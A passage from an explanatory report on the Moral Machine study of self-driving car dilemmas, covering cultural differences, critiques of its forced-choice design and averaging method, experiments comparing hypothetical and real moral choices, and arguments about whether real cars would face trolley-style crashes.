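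The labels fit only loosely. When Awad and colleagues divided the countries more finely into nine groups, Hungary and Mongolia landed in the same group as France, and Turkey joined Peru and Argentina. They compared these groups with an established map of world cultures and matched each group to its most common culture. About 59% of the countries belonged to the culture matched to their group. This is far better than random grouping, but many countries' answers still did not follow the culture the map assigned them.

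The researchers also looked for national characteristics associated with the scores. They measured each association with a rank correlation, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match exactly.

| National characteristic | Preference that was stronger | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More individualistic culture | Sparing more characters | 0.50 |
| More individualistic culture | Sparing the young | 0.43 |
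| Stronger rule of law | Sparing those who cross legally | 0.30 |
| Greater income inequality | Sparing people of higher status | 0.41 |
| Better health and survival for women relative to men | Sparing women | 0.29 |

Awad and colleagues offer plausible explanations. Collectivist cultures emphasize respect for older people more, which could weaken the preference for the young. People in countries with weak institutions may be more forgiving of jaywalkers because they see more rule-breaking go unpunished. The researchers do not claim to have shown what causes these patterns, and some of the effects are small. A country one standard deviation higher on the rule of law scored only 3.4 percentage points higher on sparing the law-abiding.

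Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the finding about inequality may partly reflect who visited the website rather than what each country as a whole believes. Wealthier people were more likely to take part, especially in unequal countries, and they may favor characters like themselves. The researchers take the correlations as evidence that the data are sound, because random clicking would not correlate with independent facts about countries. That is a good reason to think the answers contain real information, but it does not show that the visitors represent their countries, since answers from a skewed sample can also correlate with such facts.

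### The limits the researchers admitted

Visitors chose to come to the site. Most had been to college and most were in their twenties or thirties, and only 27% of those who gave their details were women. Awad and colleagues tested how much this mattered for the United States by reweighting the American respondents to match census data on age, gender, income and education. The preferences kept their direction and order, except for the small preference for pedestrians over passengers. Reweighting assumes, without testing it, that people who visited the site think like people of the same age, gender, income and education who didn't. The researchers did not reweight the responses from the other 129 countries.

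Awad and colleagues argue that the sample may resemble the tech-minded people who will be the first to use self-driving cars. That would make the data useful to a company planning its first sales. But the cars also put pedestrians who don't buy them at risk, so the opinions of early buyers cannot stand in for those of everyone on the road. The researchers warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word, and in the manuscript they hope governments will organize inclusive public consultations.

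The scenarios also assumed that the car could predict with certainty who would die under each option and identify everyone's age and occupation without error, which no real car can do. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions "technologically unrealistic" but say that they needed them to keep the project manageable. Adding even a few levels of probability for each death would have multiplied the 26 million scenarios many times over. We therefore can't tell from the answers whether someone who would spare a child over an adult would still do so if the car's identification of them were only 60% certain.

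The visitors also had no relationship to the characters. The 2015 surveys had found that imagining a relative in the car made only a modest difference to moral judgements, but those surveys covered only Americans. The crashes were imaginary too, and Awad and colleagues thought preferences might change once cars had killed identifiable people. They presented their data as a baseline for measuring that change.

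### The same website with trolleys

In June 2017 the researchers added a "Classic" mode to the site, which showed the Switch, Loop and Footbridge cases. It supplied the data for the 2020 study of 42 countries by Awad and colleagues. The main Moral Machine varies who is at risk, while the classic cases always set five people against one and vary how the one person dies.

Visitors who tried the classic cases were much less willing to endorse pushing the heavy man in Footbridge than switching the trolley, although the number of deaths was the same. The main experiment could not have detected this difference, because nobody in its scenarios dies as a means of saving others, as the heavy man does. The other group would survive just as well if the victims were not there. The low score for staying on course therefore doesn't show that people care only about who dies and not about how.

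The classic cases also gave a more uniform pattern across countries. In all 42 countries, support for Loop fell between support for Switch and support for Footbridge. The gap between Switch and Loop was small and became more similar across countries as the samples grew. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more among countries with large samples, which suggests real cultural differences in how people regard pushing someone to his death. Awad and colleagues infer that a common way of thinking produces the order, while culture affects how willing people are to sacrifice anyone at all.

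That willingness was greater in countries with high *relational mobility*, where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones. Across the 23 countries with data, the correlation was 0.67 for Switch and 0.64 for Footbridge, and it remained after the researchers controlled for wealth, religiosity and individualism. Asian countries accounted for most of the correlation. The researchers suggest that people who endorse the sacrifice look less trustworthy to others, which hurts them more where friends are hard to replace. They leave open whether this pressure changes what people believe or only what they are willing to say, and there is no way to tell from clicks on a website.

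## Do those answers show what people want from self-driving cars?

The Moral Machine made visitors choose which group would die, so anyone who thought a car should ignore age or sex had no way to say so. In 2020, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray argued that this forced choice had made people appear to want cars to treat lives unequally. The Moral Machine team replied that Bigman and Gray's own questions pushed people toward equal treatment.

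### Adding a third option

*Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) reported three online studies. The first had 1,174 American and 1,178 British participants, recruited to resemble their countries' populations in age, gender and ethnicity, though older people were somewhat underrepresented. Participants answered a separate question about each attribute, such as whether cars should be programmed to kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. Roughly half the participants, chosen at random, had only those two options. The others could also say that the car should treat the lives of both groups equally.

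When the only options were to save women or save men, 87.7% of people chose women, but when equal treatment was a third option, 97.9% chose it. Different people answered each version, but they were assigned at random, so the groups are comparable. Most people who would save women if they had to choose would therefore rather have the car ignore gender.

Bigman and Gray's two-option results match the Moral Machine's in the direction of the preferences but not always in their strength, though Bigman and Gray call the match close. If 87.7% of choices favor women, the AMCE is about 0.75, whereas the Moral Machine's AMCE for gender was lower than its AMCE of 0.49 for age. People asked directly about gender have nothing else to consider, but in the Moral Machine's dilemmas, someone with a slight preference for women could choose based on the traffic signal instead.

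The third option did not mention killing, which might have made it more appealing. In their second study, with 843 Americans from an online panel, Bigman and Gray reworded it to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Most participants still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). The main exception was that 53.1% preferred to spare law-abiding people over lawbreakers.

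In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. The first car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car would have to swerve. The second car's decisions also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car got 89.9% of the votes. But this was also a forced choice, and the second car combined several personal features. Neither car matched the view of someone who wanted cars to favor children but not executives, so the result is much better evidence against considering all those features together than against considering age.

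Bigman and Gray also imagine a Moral Machine that made visitors choose between Black and white people. The combined answers might reveal racial bias, but they would not show that people want to share the road with racist cars. So a preference people show when forced to choose may not be one they would endorse as a rule.

### The Moral Machine team's reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in their reply to Bigman and Gray, accept that visitors could not explicitly ask for equality, but point out that visitors could still ignore a feature such as age. Someone who thought age should not matter could decide every age dilemma by the traffic signals, or by whether the car had to swerve. If millions had done this, the score for age would have been near zero. That is a fair point, but the website never told visitors that this was how to vote for equality.

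Awad and colleagues object mainly to the wording. In the first study, the first two options stated that the car would kill someone, while the third mentioned only equal treatment. They suggest an equally accurate alternative, that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They note that even Bigman and Gray's milder rewording reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

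That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the first study sampled two countries and the second used an American online panel. Attractive wording also can't explain all the results. In the first study, equality was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer. If participants had chosen equality only because the phrase sounded pleasant, they should have chosen it there too.

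The team also had unpublished data from a page with nine sliders, one for each preference, that visitors could open after their thirteen dilemmas. The age slider, for example, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and a visitor could set it in the middle to value both equally. Each slider started at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on their answers to the dilemmas. More than 99% of those who saw the page moved at least one slider, leaving 585,531 people in the analysis.

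Their settings still clearly favored people over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, the young over the old, and pedestrians who crossed legally. The most common setting was equality for gender, fitness, staying on course versus swerving, and pedestrians versus passengers. The only clear conflict was over status, where visitors had favored high-status characters in the dilemmas but mostly chose equal treatment on the sliders. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the dilemmas may have revealed a bias that visitors would not want cars to act on.

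The sliders' starting positions could have nudged visitors towards repeating their earlier answers. The team ran a stricter analysis that counted only the sliders visitors had moved, and found the same pattern. This only partly solves the problem, because people often adjust too little from a suggested starting point. Still, the result for status shows that visitors did move away from their earlier choices.

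The two teams disagree less than their exchange suggests. Both found that people who are given the option mostly choose to have cars ignore gender, fitness and status. The teams disagree mainly about age, and to a lesser extent about jaywalking.

### What would equal treatment mean?

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the idea of a car that "treats people equally" combines two ideas. One is impartiality, meaning that the victims' personal characteristics must not influence the choice. The other is a rule for deciding what the car should do, since it still has to go somewhere.

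Suppose a car will hit a woman if it stays on course and a man if it swerves. Choosing at random gives each an even chance of survival. If the car follows a rule of never swerving, it kills the woman simply because she is in the way. That rule is impartial, but it does not give her an equal chance of survival. Some cases need a combination of rules. If a car will kill a mother and her child unless it swerves into one of them, never swerving kills both. The car could instead rule out staying on course and choose at random which of the two to hit.

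Paulo and colleagues tested which rules people like by giving 102 participants dilemmas about age, gender and status. In each dilemma, participants could choose either victim or an impartial rule. The rule was not intervening, choosing at random, or alternating between the two kinds of victim. Participants chose not intervening 76% of the time it was offered, random choice 67% and alternation 61%.

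The type of victim mattered more. Participants chose impartiality in 90% of the gender dilemmas and 74% of the status dilemmas, but in only 41% of the age dilemmas, saving the young person in the rest. In Bigman and Gray's studies, 77.3% had chosen equality between young and old with the original wording and 61.1% with the new wording. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from naming a specific rule instead of asking about equality directly. Their sample is small, so the 41% could easily be off by several points, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the 36-point gap with the 77.3%.

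This result is especially informative because Bigman worked on both projects. Many people seem to like the idea of treating people equally regardless of age but are less happy with a rule that could kill the child.

Paulo and colleagues also reinterpret experiments by Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara, who found that people were less outraged by cars that chose victims at random than by cars that deliberately targeted a group. Participants may have liked random choice only because it was impartial. The popularity of not intervening supports this reading, although it could also reflect a general reluctance to make the car act.

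### How an average can mislead

An AMCE can hide disagreement, as the age score showed, or suggest a preference that most people don't have. Suppose 80% of respondents don't care about gender and choose at random, while the other 20% always save women. Women's chance of being spared is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, and men's is 0.4. The AMCE is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which looks like a public preference for women even though most respondents have none.

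Two other imagined populations would produce the same score.

| Imagined respondents | Women's chance of being spared | AMCE |
|---|---|---|
| 80% choose at random, 20% always save women | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| All save women in six dilemmas out of ten | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 60% always save women, 40% always save men | 0.6 | 0.2 |

In the first population, a car that ignored gender would suit most people. In the third, it would suit nobody.

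An AMCE can even favor one group when most respondents prefer the other. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows this for surveys about election candidates. Suppose that 40% of respondents always save women over men. The other 60% prefer to save men, but when only one group is crossing legally, they always save that group. If this happens in 80% of dilemmas, and women are the legal group in half of those, the majority will save women in 40% of all dilemmas. Women's overall chance of being saved is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 and men's is 0.36, so the AMCE is 0.28 in women's favor, even though most respondents would save the men if everything else were equal.

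The score also depends on the mix of dilemmas, as de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai point out about the AMCE in general. If the groups in this example differed in legality in only 20% of dilemmas, the same respondents would produce an AMCE of −0.08, a slight preference for men. The Moral Machine's designers had to choose a mix without knowing what real crashes would look like. Awad and colleagues say that even the frequency of such dilemmas is extremely hard to estimate.

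*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* defends the AMCE as a meaningful way to combine individual preferences. The defense is more persuasive for elections than for cars. A candidate may only want to know how many votes a characteristic will gain on average, whether they come from a devoted minority or a mildly favorable majority. But a company deciding whether its cars should take gender into account needs to know how many people want them to.

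A small minority cannot produce a large average score, because no respondent can contribute more than 1. If each visitor counts equally, a score of 0.49 for age means that at least 49% of visitors leaned towards the young, but the score of 0.06 for staying on course could come from as few as 6%. The sliders also help show how widely a preference is shared, because they record individual positions. For gender, the most common position was equality, so a minority with strong views may account for much of the average.

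### Who answered, and would they answer the same way again?

The Moral Machine's size makes its scores very precise but does not make its visitors representative. The standard error of the age score is only 0.0008, but it measures uncertainty due to chance, not bias from who chose to visit. Rahwan (2018) says in the study's *Reporting Summary* that the researchers had demographic information for only 586,000 of the 2.3 million visitors, so they know little about the rest.

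The worldwide scores also depend on how many visitors came from each country. Awad and colleagues considered weighting every country equally, but Luxembourg would then count as much as India. Weighting by population would let a few large countries dominate. The researchers kept the visitors' actual proportions and acknowledged that all three choices can be criticized.

In Bigman and Gray's first study, more representative samples showed preferences in the same direction when people had only two options, so the Moral Machine's unusual visitors probably didn't create the main preferences. But those samples came only from the United States and Britain. We therefore can't use them to determine whether the weaker preference for the young in the Moral Machine's Eastern cluster reflects the countries in that cluster or just the people there who found the website.

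People may also change their minds. The Moral Machine could not test this, because it had 26 million possible scenarios and a visitor was extremely unlikely to see the same one twice. For *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked people to judge the same sacrificial dilemmas three times, about a week apart. Between 8% and 20% changed their answer about whether someone should sacrifice some people to save others. They report finding no evidence for any of the three explanations they tested, including the difficulty of the dilemmas.

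*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) studied choices closer in form to the Moral Machine's. Participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the sixty cases appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order. In the larger of the two studies, participants departed from their usual answer about 12% to 14% of the time in controversial cases, and 1% or less in cases where nearly everyone agreed. Of the 52 participants in the analysis, 47 changed their answer to a repeated case at least once.

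Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why participants changed their answers. In the controversial cases, they took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice. They also changed their answers more often when the two patients seemed about equally deserving by the participant's own standards, which the researchers estimated from all of that person's choices.

Boerstler and colleagues then trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person agreed 80% of the time, compared with 73% for models of different people. The 80% figure overstates how inconsistent people are, because some of the disagreement comes from the modelling. Models trained on answers from a perfectly consistent set of rules agreed only 89% of the time.

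The samples were small and the choices were about kidneys, so these percentages may not apply to cars. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up with more than 400 participants, found similar instability. Participants changed their answers to the same kidney case 6% to 20% of the time. Simple AI models also became worse at predicting people's choices as time passed, which suggests that some of the changes came from shifting priorities rather than random mistakes.

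Random changes of mind should not create a preference in the average answer. If everyone always meant to save the young but chose the old group by mistake 10% of the time, the AMCE would fall from 1 to 0.8. Unstable answers are a more serious problem for a car that tries to follow its owner's values, or for a policy on which the public is almost evenly divided.

Changes caused by the question itself do not cancel out in this way. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) found that moral judgments can fully reverse when researchers elicit them with a different task. People may sometimes form a preference while answering instead of reporting one they already had. Awad and colleagues allow for this in their reply, saying the two methods may have tapped "fragmented, inconsistent preferences" that have not yet settled.

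### Which findings hold up?

The table compares the Moral Machine's results with those from Bigman and Gray's first two studies, which offered equality as an option.

| Preference | Moral Machine dilemmas | Moral Machine sliders | Bigman and Gray, with equality offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| People over pets | Strong | Strong | Not asked |
| More lives | Strong | Strong | Saving more was the most common answer |
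| The young | Strong | Strong | 77.3% chose equality, or 61.1% after rewording |
| People crossing legally | Moderate | Strong | Most chose equality at first, but 53.1% favored the lawful after rewording |
| Higher status | Weaker | Equality most common | Equality most common, with 84.7% after rewording |
| The fit | Weaker | Equality most common | Equality most common, with 88.8% after rewording |
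| Women | Weaker | Equality most common | 97.9% chose equality, or 92.6% after rewording |

Saving more lives is the only preference that holds up in all three columns. The preference for sparing people over pets may be just as robust, but Bigman and Gray did not test it. The evidence also consistently suggests that people don't want cars to consider gender, fitness or status, because support for those distinctions largely disappears once people can reject them.

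People clearly lean towards sparing the young when they have to choose, but the share who want cars to follow that preference varies widely between studies. It ranges from at most 23% in Bigman and Gray's first study to 59% in the study by Paulo and colleagues. A designer who wanted to follow public opinion on age would first have to decide which question to ask people.

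## Do people act as they say they would?

Surveys such as the Moral Machine record what people say should be chosen in an imagined case. Psychologists compared such answers with behavior by staging sacrificial dilemmas in which the harm is real, or seems real, but is much milder than death. They found that people's answers predict their behavior only weakly, and that the share willing to sacrifice the few can change considerably when the choice is no longer imaginary.

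### Five mice or one

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, ran the best-known of these experiments with students at Ghent University. The students first went online and rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice someone to save more people in each of ten trolley-style dilemmas. One to two weeks later, each student came alone to a laboratory with a shock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter said that the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

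Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 84% pressed the button. Another 83 students only read a description of the experiment, and 66% of them said they would press it. Students were therefore about twice as likely to let the five mice suffer in the imagined version (34%) as in the real one (16%).

The questionnaire predicted what students said they would do about the mice, but it did not significantly predict what they did. Each one-unit rise in a student's score for favoring sacrifice multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14 in the imagined version and by 1.35 in the real one, though the second figure could easily be due to chance. In the real version, students with higher scores did press the button sooner, doubt their decision less and feel less uncomfortable about it.

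Students with more psychopathic traits were more favorable to sacrifice in the questionnaire, as in earlier studies, but they were no more likely to press the real button. Some psychologists had taken the questionnaire pattern as a sign that people who would kill one to save five simply lack empathy. Bostyn and colleagues conclude that those who pressed the button were trying to reduce suffering.

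The students did not fully believe the shocks were real. When asked afterwards, they said they had been 55% certain, on average, that the mice would not receive any. Still, only 12 had been completely certain, most had felt very uncomfortable, and excluding those 12 did not change the results.

### How strong is the evidence of a gap?

The claim that answers don't predict behavior has weaker evidence behind it than the finding that more people pressed the real button. Evans and Brandt (2019), in a commentary on the experiment, pointed out that a significant link in one group and a nonsignificant link in another do not show that the two links differ. They tested the difference directly and found it was not significant. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the real-life figure of 1.35, so the data are compatible both with no link and with a link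 as strong as the one in the imagined version.

The timing also differed. The students in the imagined version answered the mouse question straight after the questionnaire, while the others entered the laboratory at least a week later. People often change their answers to the same dilemma within a week, so the delay alone could have weakened the link between the questionnaire answers and what students did in the laboratory.

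Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalysed the data using the difference between each student's ratings of the two options, sacrificing and not sacrificing. The link between this difference and the real choice fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.077, against a conventional threshold of 0.05). Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, objected to combining the ratings this way, but added that a small link would hardly change their conclusion. They also conceded that their experiment was "far from conclusive" and had too few participants to settle the point raised by Evans and Brandt.

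### Real shocks, lost meals and lost money

Bostyn and other colleagues later replaced the mice with people and delivered the shocks. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with 794 participants in total. Each participant met three people working with the researchers. Two of them would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. Bostyn explains in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* that participants redirected the shock by walking up to the third person and pressing a button on that person's shoulder.

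Participants had answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier, and this time their answers did predict their behavior. The paper calls the link moderate, while Bostyn's essay calls it "only very modest". The mouse experiment had missed this link. It appeared in the much larger sample here, but was still too weak to predict what a particular person would do.

Each participant then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn says that knowing someone's first decision did not help predict the second. This is possible even though two-thirds of participants repeated their choice, if one option was much more popular. For example, if 80% of people redirected the shock each time, two unrelated decisions would still match 68% of the time.

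Participants considered things that trolley cases usually leave out. Some thought that two people suffering together would find it easier than one person suffering alone. Others didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim and preferred to leave it to fate. A standard trolley case involves no earlier decisions, so it can't show whether someone would alternate who gets harmed, although fairness over time could matter for a machine that makes similar decisions repeatedly.

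Other experiments have used losses instead of pain. *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, by Colman, Gold and Pulford, describes their earlier work, in which participants decided whether to take donated meals from one child so that others would keep theirs. In the real version, 80% of British participants and 49% of Chinese participants intervened, compared with 91% and 73% in hypothetical cases. Making the choice real reduced people's willingness to sacrifice one for the many, the opposite of what happened with the mice. Bostyn and Roets suggest that withdrawing a benefit from a distant child may differ psychologically from causing pain to an animal in the same room. Because the effect has gone in both directions, researchers can't correct a survey simply by assuming that people would be more willing to sacrifice in real life.

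*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) used trolley dilemmas with real money at stake. Participants saw a picture of a trolley with bags on the tracks, each representing another participant's $1 bonus. The trolley would destroy the bags on whichever track it took. All 301 participants had answered life-and-death versions four to five years earlier. Those who had consistently minimized deaths were about 13 percentage points more likely to consistently minimize lost bonuses, after adjusting for age, sex and several other characteristics.

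This result is striking after so long, but in some cases one track was empty, so participants could save everyone's money without anyone losing any. In the real dilemmas, which had bags on both tracks, the difference fell to about 7 points and was only marginally significant. The stronger result may partly reflect lasting differences in how careful people are. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to minimize losses, while antisocial personality traits did not predict harmful choices, much as in the mouse experiment.

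These findings matter most for surveys in which people predict their own behavior, such as the purchase ratings that Bonnefon and colleagues collected. They matter less for the Moral Machine, where visitors judged what a car should do, because they could answer sincerely and still act differently when driving.

### Acting in virtual reality

Virtual reality lets researchers depict the deaths without hurting anyone. Navarrete, McDonald and colleagues (2012) put people in a simulated version of the switch case, and most acted to save the larger group. Those who showed stronger physical signs of emotional arousal were less likely to do so.

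In *Virtual Morality* (Francis and colleagues, 2016), more people pushed the man in a virtual reality version of the footbridge case than approved of pushing him when they read about it. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of 29 empirical and theoretical studies, reports that people generally tend to save the greater number, though the victims' ages, time pressure and other details affect the choice.

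These results resemble those from the mouse experiment, and Bostyn and colleagues cite them in support. But they note that no earlier research had established whether people choose differently in virtual reality because it is more realistic. People in a headset know that nobody will die, and some may push the man out of curiosity. The studies also often compare what people *do* in the simulation with what they *approve of* on paper, and someone might do something they consider wrong.

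*Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld and colleagues, 2017) brought the method closer to self-driving cars. Participants drove a virtual car towards two obstacles, which could be objects, animals or people, and had to choose which one to hit. Their choices fit well with a simple model in which each obstacle has a single value and drivers spare the more valuable one. However, the choices became less consistent under severe time pressure.

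Sütfeld and colleagues see this as an argument for letting software make such decisions. It also raises a problem for treating behavior as the true measure of people's values. A driver with a second to react may hit a person because of a clumsy movement, and nobody would want a car to copy that. The answers people give when they have time to think may reflect what they want from a car better than their reflexes do, even if those answers are worse at predicting how they would drive.

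### When the one who decides is a robot

Even if we knew how people would act, we would not know what they expect from a machine. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, told participants about a runaway train in a mine that would kill several workers unless someone diverted it towards one. The decision fell to a human repairman in some versions and to a repair robot in others. Participants expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice the one worker, and they blamed the robot more if it did nothing. They blamed the human more for diverting the train than for leaving it alone.

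People could therefore blame a machine that copied typical human choices for conduct they would excuse in a human. This experiment used an imaginary story too, so it cannot show how people would react to a real robot after a real death.

### Are the cases too strange to be useful?

*External validity* is the degree to which a study's results hold outside the study. Psychologists were questioning the external validity of trolley cases before anyone staged one with a shock machine and live mice. In *Revisiting external validity*, Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) argued that the cases amuse people more than they trouble them, bear little resemblance to the moral situations people encounter, and may not engage the same mental processes.

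There is some evidence that a dilemma's strangeness affects people's answers. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* (Körner and Deutsch) reports that people are less willing to break a moral rule for the greater good when a story's options or consequences are implausible. People apparently don't simply accept the story as told. If they doubt that a man's body could stop a trolley, they have a practical as well as a moral reason not to push him.

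Another problem is that saving the greater number usually requires acting, while respecting the rule against harming people requires doing nothing. *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)* notes that someone who refuses to push may therefore simply prefer inaction. Newer sets of dilemmas, some based on historical events, separate this preference from respect for the rule. The Moral Machine also avoids the problem, since either group can be in the car's path.

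In *Sidetracked by trolleys* (2015), the philosopher Guy Kahane raised the more specific objection that these cases reveal little or nothing about utilitarian thinking, although psychologists routinely call the choice to sacrifice one person "utilitarian". Utilitarianism demands impartial concern for everyone's welfare, which might mean giving up a great deal to help distant strangers. Someone without that concern can approve of pushing the man merely because harming him doesn't bother them much. In a later exchange with the psychologist Paul Conway, Kahane added that the moral dilemmas we care about go far beyond these cases. Conway, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, defends them as a way to study psychological processes and gives more familiar examples with the same structure, such as a vaccine that will harm a few people but save many more.

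Plunkett and Greene reply that the critics misunderstand the purpose of trolley cases, which is to help explain how people make moral judgments. They compare the cases to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. The illusion helps explain how vision works, and nobody rejects it for failing to predict who needs glasses. Likewise, the contrast between people's answers to the switch case and Footbridge would need explaining even if everyone gave the same pair of answers. They explain it with the dual-process theory, which holds that both cases prompt people to weigh harms and benefits, but that pushing someone also triggers a strong negative emotional response. They cite studies in which patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion approved of sacrifices like the one in Footbridge more often than other people did.

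Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) offer a different defense. They argue that few of us will ever have to make such a choice, but we do judge people who make one, and hypothetical cases can help explain those judgments. Bostyn and Roets agree, and say they never meant to suggest that trolley dilemmas should be abandoned. This defense suits research on machines especially well, because most people will be judging a self-driving car's decision rather than making it.

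Plunkett and Greene's reply successfully defends the purpose of the cases, but their explanation of the contrast is disputed. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the dual-process theory, calls the evidence for the theory's few testable predictions contradictory, tenuous or equivocal. Part of the contrast might also arise because using a man's body as a brake is a less believable way to save five people than flipping a switch. But the contrast doesn't seem to depend on life-and-death stakes. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014) describes earlier research in which the usual pattern persisted when the victims stood to lose a job, income or property instead of their lives.

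## Would a self-driving car ever face such a choice?

Some critics reject trolley cases about cars because they think no real car will ever face one. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, lists their usual complaints: the cases allow only two options, fix the outcomes in advance, assume that the car knows its surroundings perfectly, and are too improbable to matter. Two philosophers argue more specifically from how cars work. Johannes Himmelreich doubts that a car in such an emergency would have a meaningful choice. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, argues that the car should brake in a straight line.

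One of Goodall's examples illustrates the complaint about two options. A child runs into the road in front of a tunnel, and the car can either stay in the road and probably kill the child, or hit the tunnel entrance and kill its own occupant. A real car could do something in between, swerving as far as possible without touching the wall in the hope that the child moves far enough to survive. Goodall accepts the two-option version because it keeps the discussion manageable. The Moral Machine team makes a similar point in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), saying that a realistic crash involves so many factors that we would learn only about that crash from people's answers.

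### Too slow to need a choice, too fast to make one

A trolley case for a car requires a collision that the car cannot avoid and enough control to decide whom it harms. As Keeling recounts, Himmelreich doubts that a car could meet both conditions. If it is moving slowly enough to choose, it can usually avoid the crash, and at speeds where it can't, it has too little control to choose. A breakdown is unlikely to create such a case either, because a fault serious enough to make a crash unavoidable will probably also take away the car's control. Himmelreich calls this a tension rather than a contradiction, and says it depends on engineering questions that he cannot settle.

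Some simple physics helps to show how serious the tension is. A car that brakes as hard as its tyres allow stops within a distance of

*v*² ÷ (2*μg*)

where *v* is its speed, *μ* measures how well the tyres grip the road, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². On a dry road *μ* is about 0.8. From 40 mph (17.9 m/s), the car therefore needs about 20 metres, not counting its reaction time. If it instead used all its grip to steer, it would take about 0.6 seconds to move 1.5 metres sideways, which is roughly enough to miss a pedestrian.

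| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to move 1.5 m sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 5 m | 6 m |
| 40 mph | 20 m | 11 m |
| 70 mph | 62 m | 19 m |

Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, but steering distance grows only in proportion to speed. Above about 22 mph, a car can therefore steer around some things that it is too close to stop for. At 40 mph, this applies to anything between 11 and 20 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in about half a second. These figures overstate the benefit of steering, because they assume that the tyres provide their full sideways grip at once, and the car would still be moving sideways at about 11 mph as it passed the pedestrian. Even so, there seems to be a short period in which the car can't stop but can still turn, and a computer can do a lot of computation in half a second.

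Himmelreich's argument is stronger when the choice is between a pedestrian and the car's own passenger. At low speeds the pedestrian might die, but the passenger would probably only be injured. Davnall cites supporting figures that put a driver's risk of death in a frontal crash at 3% at 30 mph and 17% at 40 mph. The argument is weaker against one of Lin's cases, where a car must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old woman, because neither has a car body to protect her.

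### The case for braking in a straight line

Davnall considers a well-maintained car that will hit something whether it brakes in a straight line or swerves while braking. Neither obstacle is another moving vehicle. Tyres grip better when they roll than when they slide, and braking and turning share the tyres' limited grip, so the harder a car turns, the less it can brake without skidding.

The two forces act at right angles, so the squares of their shares of the grip can add up to at most 1. A car that uses 60% of its grip to steer has √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8, or 80%, left for braking. Suppose a car is travelling at 40 mph and someone is standing 15 metres ahead. If the car brakes in a straight line, it hits that person at about 21 mph. If it uses 60% of its grip to steer, it moves nearly 2.5 metres to the side over the same distance, but hits anyone standing there at about 26 mph. That 5 mph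 difference matters, because a study that Davnall quotes found that a pedestrian's risk of death is more than twice as high at 31 mph as at 25 mph.

Swerving also leaves less room for error. A car that loses its grip while turning may spin and hit something side-on, and Davnall cites a 25% risk of death for a driver struck from the side at 30 mph, compared with 3% in a frontal crash. Pedestrians may also jump into the path of a swerving car, since its path is harder to predict than that of a car braking in its lane.

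These risks might still be worth taking if the car could determine that hitting whatever was ahead would be much worse. Davnall argues that it will hardly ever be able to. Its sensors can't distinguish an executive from a criminal, so it would need constant access to personal records about everyone nearby. It may not be able to count the people either, since others could be standing behind those it detects. This is a strong argument against building the Moral Machine's preferences about status into cars. It is less convincing about the number of people, because people could be hidden in either group, and a car that detects twenty people ahead and one to the side doesn't need an exact count.

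Davnall claims to have solved only the single-vehicle case. If a truck is coming head-on, stopping does little to soften the collision, and mounting a low kerb might be safer. If a tarpaulin blows into the road while a truck is following closely, the car may do better to brake gently and drive through it. For crashes involving several vehicles, Davnall says only that an emergency stop is "at least good enough to be worth considering". The argument also depends on working brakes, whereas in the Moral Machine the brakes have always failed. Davnall replies that modern brakes rarely fail without warning, and that a self-driving car could monitor them and require a service.

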